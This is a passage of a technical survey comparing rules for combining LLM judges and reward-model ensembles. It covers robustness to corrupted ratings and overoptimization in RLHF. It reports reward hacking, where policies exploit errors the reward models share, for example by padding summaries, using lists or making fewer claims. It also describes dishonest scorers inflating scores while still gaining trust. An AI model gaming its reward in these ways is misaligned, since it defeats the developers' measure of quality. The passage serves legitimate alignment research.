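Failures that the software could detect were much rarer than one in six. The 13 judges produced unreadable output for 0.6% of ratings on HelpSteer 2, 3.4% on HelpSteer 3 and none on UltraFeedback. Acharya and colleagues report a maximum of 33% on HelpSteer 3 and attribute it to Gemma-4B, the smallest judge, but the chart in their workshop version shows no rate above 16% for any of the 13 judges. The published averages imply that the 33% belongs to one of three Claude models that they added for that dataset.

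At such low failure rates, replacing the mean gains little. Suppose the true score is 3 and the mean of three judges normally has an error of about 1. If each judge returns a zero 0.6% of the time, one zero lowers the mean by a point on about 1.8% of the items, which raises its overall error by about 0.9%. Using the geometric median on clean data typically raises the error by the same amount. On HelpSteer 3, where failures were more common, a zero means "no preference", so it adds less error.

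The experiment didn't measure how the rules handle real failures. Acharya and colleagues dropped unreadable ratings from the clean data and replaced them with artificial corruption in the other tests. In practice, developers can also ask the judge again or leave out its rating. Other real errors, such as a judge praising everything, are harder to detect. The clean data still contain these errors, and the mean was slightly more accurate there.

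In one control, Acharya and colleagues replaced some ratings with the true scores plus unbiased Gaussian noise (standard deviation 0.8) instead of harmful corruption. All three rules became more accurate with more replacements, because the noisy copies were closer to the truth than the real judges' ratings. The mean did slightly better than the medians. This shows that the geometric median's advantage depends on biased corruption, but it doesn't show that real judges' errors are biased in this way.

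### What the error bounds guarantee

Acharya and colleagues also prove an upper and a lower bound on the error. For the upper bound, they first show that most ratings probably lie within a certain radius of the truth. They then use Minsker's lemma to show that the geometric median lies within a fixed multiple of that radius. The radius grows with the judges' ordinary error and with the square root of the number of qualities.

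The lower bound on error applies to every possible rule. Adding judges shrinks the part that comes from ordinary noise, but the part that comes from corruption remains even with unlimited judges, because the same ratings could have come from two different true scores.

They describe the two bounds as matching on ordinary noise, but they acknowledge in their appendix that no part of their upper bound shrinks as judges are added. The guarantee is also very weak for small panels. With three independent judges, the theorem guarantees at most a 31% probability that its bound holds. If a tenth of the ratings are corrupted and the theorem's safety margin is set to the value they recommend, raising that probability to 95% takes about 150 judges. The version for correlated judges guarantees nothing for three judges with the correlations they measured.

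### How independent were the judges?

The average correlation between two judges' scores was 0.49 on both HelpSteer datasets and 0.71 on UltraFeedback. Acharya and colleagues put these numbers into the effective-number formula and conclude that a panel is equivalent to at most about two independent judges on HelpSteer, or 1.4 on UltraFeedback. But the formula requires the correlation between judges' errors, and scores also correlate because some answers are better than others. For example, two judges that were always right would have perfectly correlated scores and no errors.

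Their other measurement, whether each judge's rating was close to the reference, is more relevant. The correlations between judges were 0.45 to 0.53, similar to the error correlations other researchers have found. With correlations this high, three judges are worth about 1.5 independent ones.

They recommend panels of about three judges, because the error fell sharply from one judge to three and then leveled off. However, they tested at most four judges, and a median needs five to withstand two failures, so the experiment can't rule out a benefit from larger panels.

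### Other comparisons

*Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting where deliberate manipulation is more likely. In its simulated network, strangers use their own computers to score answers and earn rewards for agreeing with the combined score. Dishonest participants raise scores, lower them or add noise. Every score stays between 0 and 10, so a range check wouldn't catch them. Medians and trimmed means, which drop the highest and lowest scores before averaging, followed a measure of true quality more closely than the plain mean did. The scorers were small text-comparison models rather than prompted judges, but the result suggests that robust rules can help even when every score is in range.

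They also tested weights that rise or fall with each participant's record. A participant gains trust whenever their score is less than 5 points from the combined one. Someone who inflates every score by 3 points can therefore keep gaining trust, though more slowly than an honest participant, until both reach the maximum weight.

Several recent benchmarks use medians without testing whether they are more accurate:

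- *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal advice, compares the two rules on 168,383 sets of three scores. In two categories, switching from the median to the mean would move more than half of the scores by over 0.05. Scores of 1, 1 and 0, for example, have a median of 1 and a mean of 0.67. This shows that the choice affects the results, but not which rule is closer to the truth.
- *FactoryBench* (2026), on industrial machines, uses GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 as judges. At least two of them gave the same verdict on 99.4% of 6,617 answers. Their average scores were between 0.07 and 0.10 out of 1, so much of this agreement came from answers that all three rated zero.
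- *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) takes the median of five judges on each kind of harm. In its example, four judges give a harm score of about 0.1 and one gives 0.6, so the median is 0.1 and the mean is 0.2. The median is the better summary unless the fifth judge has noticed a danger that the others missed.

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) combines one judge's scores across different wordings of the same prompt. On three datasets, the average had a correlation of 0.54 or 0.55 with human scores, while the most common score had 0.44 to 0.47. Keeping only the items on which more than half of the wordings agreed gave 0.55 to 0.63, but this leaves out the items with no majority score. Adding those items back with their average scores did better than plain averaging on one dataset and worse on the other two.

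A single good judge can also beat the median of a panel. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median of three language models never beat the most accurate judge in the comparison, and on HelpSteer 2 it was significantly worse. The comparison favors the single judge, because the researchers used the same data to identify the most accurate one. The median also shared many mistakes with a separate decision model, giving the same wrong answer on 73 of the 84 items where that model was confidently wrong. Kohli found a similar pattern with majority votes on two other datasets, where the best of nine judges beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

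### Accurate scores and good choices

A rule with lower error also doesn't always choose better answers. A judge that scores every answer one point too low has a large error but ranks the answers perfectly. Acharya and colleagues found that Claude models scored UltraFeedback answers well below the GPT-4 reference, by up to 0.8 points on truthfulness, but note that these models rank answers well. A rule that corrects for strict judges would therefore look more accurate in this experiment, but might not pick better answers.

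Acharya and colleagues suggest the geometric median as a possible default for reward-model ensembles too, but they didn't train a policy or select answers with the combined scores. They think the most important next step is to test the rules on natural failures in a real alignment task.

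## Does the choice of rule matter when a language model is optimized against the ensemble?

With best-of-*n*, the choice of rule has usually mattered little. The mean, median and minimum select answers of similar quality, usually with the mean slightly ahead. In reinforcement learning, penalizing disagreement among the reward models helped clearly in one early study and hardly at all in another. No rule has prevented the policy from exploiting errors they all share.

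### Why optimization is a harder test than scoring

During optimization, the combined reward influences which answers it will score, whereas a panel of judges scores answers that someone else chose. The combined reward determines which answers the policy gives, so the answers it overrates turn up far more often than they would by chance. Liu and colleagues conclude that a reward model must be reliable on the answers that optimization will explore, as well as on the comparisons it was trained on.

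Eisenstein and colleagues measured this effect on summaries of Reddit posts. Their largest reward models gave a random summary an average score of 0.67. When one of these models selected the best of 64 summaries, it gave its choices an average of 2.88. Reward models built on other pretrained copies gave the same summaries an average of 2.35, so the improvement was about three quarters as large by their scores. The gap between the two averages grew from 0.15 points when the model chose from two summaries to 0.53 when it chose from 64. The true gap may be larger, because all these models were trained on the same human comparisons and probably share some errors.

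In theory, the choice of rule could matter enormously here. Suppose each of five reward models overrates 1% of answers by 10 points, independently of the others, and is otherwise exactly right. Among 1,000 candidates, these are the expected numbers of overrated answers:

| Rule | Faulty scores needed to overrate an answer | Overrated answers expected |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | one | 49 |
| Median | three | 0.01 |
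| Minimum | five | 0.0000001 |

If the five models' errors are independent, best-of-1,000 would almost always find an answer that the mean overrates and almost never one that the median overrates. If the models always overrate the same answers, every rule overrates about ten of the 1,000, each by the full 10 points. Errors in real ensembles are somewhere between these two cases.

### Penalizing disagreement

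The first study of ensembles as a defense against overoptimization in language models was by Coste and colleagues in 2023. Besides the mean and the lowest score, they tested uncertainty-weighted optimization, which subtracts a multiple of the variance among the models' scores:

$$R_{\text{UWO}}=\bar r-\lambda_u\cdot\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N(r_i-\bar r)^2$$

Here $\bar r$ is the mean score and $\lambda_u$ sets the penalty's strength. Suppose four models give a garbled summary 2 points and a fifth gives it 14, while all five give a plain summary 4. The garbled summary wins under the mean, 4.4 to 4. Its variance is 23.04, so with $\lambda_u=0.5$ its reward falls to −7.12, below the plain summary's 4. The plain summary also wins under the median and the minimum.

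Unusually high scores also increase the variance penalty. In this example, raising the fifth model's score from 2 to 14 lowers the combined reward by about 9 points, whereas the mean, the median and the minimum never fall when a score rises.

Coste and colleagues used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters to label pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. They trained ensembles of five proxy reward models, some on the clean labels and others with 25% of the labels flipped. The proxies came in three sizes, from 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model with 1.4 billion parameters against the ensembles, using best-of-*n* with up to 12,500 samples and PPO (proximal policy optimization), the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF at the time.

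With best-of-*n* and proxies of 44 million parameters, all three rules raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single proxy when the labels were clean, and by up to about 75% when they were noisy. Only the mean showed any overoptimization, and only with noisy labels. These percentages depend on where the gold scale has its zero, so win rates are easier to interpret. The table shows how often each rule's answers beat those obtained with a single proxy, according to the gold model, when the labels were noisy:

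| Method | Proxy size | Mean | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-12,500 | 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-12,500 | 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| Best-of-12,500 | 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| PPO | 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| PPO | 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% |

Penalizing disagreement improved on the mean by at most 4 points with best-of-*n*, but by 7 to 8 points with PPO. With PPO and the smallest proxies, the mean was hardly better than a single model. Using the lowest score worked about as well as the variance penalty in the two comparable cases. It reached 58.3% with best-of-*n* at 44 million parameters and 57.9% with PPO at 7 million.

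PPO still overoptimized under both conservative rules without a penalty for drifting from the starting model. A small penalty of 0.01 prevented overoptimization without a noticeable loss in quality. With a single proxy reward model, preventing it required a penalty of 0.2, which considerably reduced the policy's improvement.

During PPO with noisy labels, the variance among the five reward models' scores grew about 2.5-fold under the mean but only about 20% under the uncertainty-weighted rule. This is consistent with the policy learning to exploit individual reward models under the mean. But it is weak evidence on its own, because a rule that penalizes variance will keep variance low whether or not the answers are good.

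The main results also warrant caution. Coste and colleagues used the gold score to choose the settings, which favors rules with an extra setting to tune, although most reasonable values of $\lambda_u$ worked about equally well. The gold model also produced the training labels, so if it is biased toward long answers, the experiment counts long answers as good. And a policy can stop exploiting its reward without becoming accurate. When asked for the closest airport to Seattle, the PPO policy trained on a single proxy kept repeating that the airport was a "major hub". The policy trained with the variance penalty was less repetitive, but it put the airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is actually about 14 miles south.

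They did not test a median.

### Four rules on human comparisons

Eisenstein and colleagues did test the median, also in 2023, and used human comparisons instead of a gold model's labels. They had 25 reward models for each task and size, from which they built five-member ensembles. Some ensembles combined models from five different pretraining runs, while others combined models that shared a pretraining run and differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning.

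The three tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, continuing a conversation as a helpful assistant, and summarizing news articles without introducing factual errors. The reward models had 220 million, 770 million or 3 billion parameters. A larger reward model trained on the same data judged the results. A win means that it scored the selected answer above one from the starting model. These are the win rates with the largest reward models, for best-of-64 on Reddit summaries and best-of-32 on conversations:

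| Rule | Summaries, different pretraining | Summaries, different fine-tuning | Conversations, different pretraining | Conversations, different fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 90.0% | 87.3% | 81.6% | 80.5% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 87.2% | 79.7% | 78.8% |
| Median | 88.9% | 86.7% | 79.8% | 79.0% |
| Minimum | 88.3% | 86.8% | 79.2% | 78.8% |
| Single model | 85.3% | 85.3% | 77.9% | 77.9% |

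Every ensemble beat the average single model, whichever rule it used. On summaries, ensembles of models from different pretraining runs scored 1.5 to 2.7 points higher than ensembles of models that differed only in fine-tuning, while the best and worst rules were at most 1.7 points apart. On conversations, the choice of rule mattered slightly more than the kind of ensemble, because the mean scored 1.5 to 2.4 points higher than the other rules.

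The median's win rate was 0.3 to 1.8 points below the mean's in 11 of the 12 combinations of task, model size and kind of ensemble. These comparisons reuse the same prompts and judge, so they are not independent. The conservative rules did best on summaries with the smallest reward models. When those models came from different pretraining runs, the win rate was 73.1% for subtracting the standard deviation, 72.7% for the minimum, 72.1% for the mean and 71.5% for the median.

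Eisenstein and colleagues then trained policies with PPO. The table gives the larger model's average score for the resulting Reddit summaries at the weakest drift penalty, 0.01. The results don't include the minimum.

| Reward model size | Ensemble members differ in | Mean | Median | Mean minus standard deviation | Single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | pretraining | 2.37 | 2.43 | 2.40 | 1.73 |
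| 3 billion | fine-tuning | 2.36 | 2.21 | 2.17 | 1.73 |
| 770 million | pretraining | 2.04 | 2.01 | 2.02 | 1.43 |
| 770 million | fine-tuning | 1.56 | 1.48 | 1.58 | 1.43 |
| 220 million | pretraining | −0.82 | −0.87 | −0.96 | −1.78 |
| 220 million | fine-tuning | −1.31 | −1.94 | −1.19 | −1.78 |

When the members came from different pretraining runs, the three rules were within 0.14 points of each other at every size. The median was slightly ahead at the largest size, and it also led at that size with penalties of 0.03 and 0.1. When the members differed only in fine-tuning, the gaps were wider, and the median did worse than a single model at the smallest size. The same penalty can lead to different amounts of drift under different rules, so the small gaps aren't enough to rank the rules.

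At a penalty of 0.3, the largest single reward models and all three rules applied to ensembles from different pretraining runs scored between −0.28 and −0.31. The rule made no difference because the policy had barely moved from where it started. With the smallest reward models, no rule prevented the score from falling when the penalty was weak. Under the mean, for example, weakening the penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the score from −0.34 to −0.82, even when the ensemble members came from different pretraining runs.

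Ensembles helped less here than in the experiments of Coste and colleagues, where conservative rules practically eliminated overoptimization in best-of-*n*. Human comparisons may be part of the reason, because every reward model can learn the same quirks from them. The studies also differed in model size, data and training procedure, so it isn't clear why penalizing disagreement helped PPO so much more in one than in the other.

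### Why are the gaps between rules so small?

A rough calculation reproduces the pattern in best-of-*n*. Suppose the candidates' true quality follows a Gaussian distribution with variance 1, and each of five reward models adds a Gaussian error that also has variance 1. Half of that variance comes from an error shared by all five models, and the other half is separate. If the combined score has error variance $v$, best-of-*n* achieves a fraction of about

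$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+v}}$$

of the improvement that perfect scores would give.

| Rule | Error variance $v$ | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1.00 | 71% |
| Minimum | 0.72 | 76% |
| Median | 0.64 | 78% |
| Midrange | 0.63 | 78% |
| Mean | 0.60 | 79% |

The mean, median, minimum and single model rank in the same order as on the summaries with different pretraining runs. Switching from the median to the mean gains one percentage point, while removing the shared error would raise the mean's result from 79% to 95%. The rule can reduce only the errors the models don't share, and with five models even a fairly inefficient rule removes more than half of the variance of those errors.

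Heavy-tailed separate errors would favor the median, as in the example with 1,000 candidates. The mean's small but consistent lead suggests that such errors were not common enough in these ensembles to outweigh the median's lower precision. Remaining prompt offsets could also explain the lead. Eisenstein and colleagues corrected for these offsets during training, but any that remained would have harmed the median, the minimum and the standard-deviation rule without affecting the mean's ranking. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

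### Errors that every member makes

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked at what the trained policies wrote, and found several habits that the ensembles had not prevented:

- In conversations, about half of the answers became lists. In the human comparison data, only about 8% of answers were lists, and preferred answers were no more likely to be lists than rejected ones.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length, and the amount of text they copied from the post also doubled. People had slightly preferred longer summaries, but the preferred ones were still much shorter than what the policy wrote.
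- News summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. A summary that makes fewer specific claims has fewer chances to contradict the article.

The policies in this analysis were trained on the mean, but a different rule would probably not have helped much, because policies trained on individual members showed the same tendencies. For three of the five members, training on that member alone led to about as many lists as training on the whole ensemble.

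The usual rules can't correct an error that every model in the ensemble makes. Suppose an answer's true quality is $q$ and each model's score is $r_i=q+e_i$, with every error $e_i$ at least $\delta>0$. The lowest score is then at least $q+\delta$, so any rule whose result lies between the lowest and highest scores overrates the answer by at least $\delta$. The mean, the median, the minimum and the midrange are all such rules. When the models score several qualities, the same is true of all four rules in this comparison, because their results on each quality stay within the range of the models' scores.

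Even worst-case optimization needs at least one member that doesn't overrate the answer.

The uncertainty-weighted rule can produce a score outside the range of the individual models' scores, but its penalty depends only on how much the models disagree. Suppose a padded answer deserves 2 points and the five models give it 6, 7, 7, 7 and 8, while a plain answer deserves 4 and gets 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5. The variance is 0.4 for both answers, so they receive the same penalty and the padded answer scores higher however large $\lambda_u$ is.

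Eisenstein and colleagues think that the members make the same errors because they extrapolate in the same way. Members' scores tend to differ when familiar answers are close in quality, but they can agree on answers unlike anything in the training data. The researchers suggest looking for measures of uncertainty that grow as answers become less like those data. A judge trained on the same data as the ensemble can also share its errors and give high scores to the same flawed answers. When the researchers replaced the larger reward model as judge with PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not been trained on the comparisons, they found more overoptimization in the policies trained with PPO.

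### What the proof about averaging assumes

The theorem by Monteiro Paes and colleagues gives a theoretical reason to average reward models. Let $r^*$ be the true reward, $\tilde r$ an imperfect one, and $\pi_{r^*}$ and $\pi_{\tilde r}$ the best policies for each under the same drift penalty $\lambda$. They first bound how much true reward the imperfect one costs:

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{r^*}}[r^*]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\tilde r}}[r^*]\big|\;\le\; C_\lambda\,\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(r^*)}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{start}}}\big[(\tilde r-r^*)^2\big]}$$

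The last factor is the typical error on the starting model's answers. If $\tilde r$ is the mean of $n$ independent, unbiased reward models, its expected squared error is $1/n$ of a single model's. The typical error therefore shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$, and so does the bound on the lost reward.

The proof assumes that the reward models are independent draws from one distribution, that their scores are bounded, and that the policy is the exact optimum. It also assumes that the models' expected score for every answer equals the true reward. The systematic biases that Eisenstein and colleagues found violate this last assumption, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave such biases to future work.

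The constant $C_\lambda$ can also be very large when the drift penalty is weak. Suppose one answer in a thousand is garbled, all other answers are equally good, and one of five models overrates the garbled ones by 20 points. With $\lambda=1$, a policy trained on that model alone writes garbled answers almost every time. The mean overrates them by only 4 points, so a policy trained on the mean writes them about 5% of the time. With $\lambda=0.1$, the same 4 points make nearly every answer garbled. A policy trained on the median writes them one time in a thousand for both values of $\lambda$, because the other four models don't overrate them.

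The theorem doesn't show that the mean is better than the median. If the models' errors are independent and symmetric, the median's error normally shrinks at the same rate as the mean's, but with a larger constant. Under the formula of Hahami and colleagues, the plain mean is close to optimal when the drift penalty is strong.

### Cheaper ensembles and weight averaging

Five reward models need five times the computation of one to score an answer, and pretraining each one separately takes far more still. *UMM-RM* (2025) surveys options that need less computation. Several small output layers can share one large network, or each member can have its own LoRA adapter, a small set of added parameters trained while the main network stays fixed. In a comparison the paper cites, ensembles with LoRA adapters resisted reward hacking better than those with only separate output layers, perhaps because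 members that differ only in their output layers share nearly all their errors.

Weight averaging leaves only one model to run. In 2024, Ramé and colleagues proposed WARM (weight averaged reward models), which averages the parameters of several fine-tuned reward models. If the members are close together, the averaged network's score is approximately the mean of their scores:

$$r_{\bar\theta}(x,y)\approx\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N r_{\theta_i}(x,y),\qquad \bar\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\theta_i$$

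This approximation explains why weight averaging suits reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network. The approximation usually fails for networks from separate pretraining runs, whose neurons can be in different orders. Weight averaging therefore can't easily use the kind of diversity that Eisenstein and colleagues found most helpful. It also discards the individual scores, so developers can no longer take a median, find the lowest score or measure disagreement.

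### A newer test with checkable answers

The experiments from 2023 judged quality with other models. Afrin and Shihab (2026) instead used school mathematics problems, where a program can check whether the final answer is right. A small language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 answers to each problem, and five reward models selected one. On 120 test problems, the results were:

| Rule | Problems solved |
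|---|---|
| Minimum | 13 |
| Mean minus an uncertainty penalty | 13 |
| Weights based on error correlations | 13 |
| Mean | 12 |
| CARE, which models shared causes of error | 11 |
| Best single model | 9 |

The conservative rules beat the mean by one problem out of 120, so the test provides no evidence that any of them is better. The average five-model panel solved 2.8 percentage points more problems than the average single model (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The mean also overstated the quality of the selected answers less than the best single model did.

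At least one of the 32 answers was correct for 44 of the 120 problems, but no rule picked a correct answer for more than 13. Only about 3% of the language model's answers were correct, and a stronger model might show clearer differences between the rules. Afrin and Shihab didn't include a median in this comparison. They also trained policies with direct preference optimization, but with only three runs for each method, they couldn't tell whether the choice of training data made a difference.

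### The rules that nobody seems to have tried

Several limited searches of recent preprints found no study that trains a language model on the geometric median of reward vectors or on a minimax center. Such a study may still exist, perhaps using different names for these rules.

The closest work on the geometric median is *Byzantine-Robust Federated Linear Bandits* (2022). Several agents repeatedly choose among options whose rewards depend linearly on known features, and a server combines what they learn. Because some agents may send arbitrary false data, the server takes the geometric median of their updates, using a version of Weiszfeld's method. Combining estimates of a linear reward is quite different from combining neural reward models while a language model is optimized against them. Acharya and colleagues' experiment with AI judges, described in the previous section, tested only the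 accuracy of the scores.

The closest work on the minimax center is the driving example by Lazzati and Metelli, who don't train a policy on the result. Kleine Buening and colleagues' method produces a policy, but it uses the coordinate-wise median and is also untested on language models.

*MC-GRPO* (2026) also uses a median in reinforcement learning, but it takes the median of the rewards for a group of answers to the same prompt and doesn't combine reward models. GRPO judges each answer by comparing its reward with the group's average, and MC-GRPO uses the group's median instead. The change helps most when the group is very small, because one unusual reward can then distort the average.

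In most ensembles, each reward model gives an answer a single score. The geometric median of single scores is the ordinary median, so Eisenstein and colleagues' results apply to it directly. No comparable results exist for ensembles whose models score several qualities.

The midrange looks risky for training, even though it does about as well as the median in the Gaussian calculation. One faulty score moves the midrange further than it moves the mean, so a policy would gain more from exploiting a single faulty reward model.
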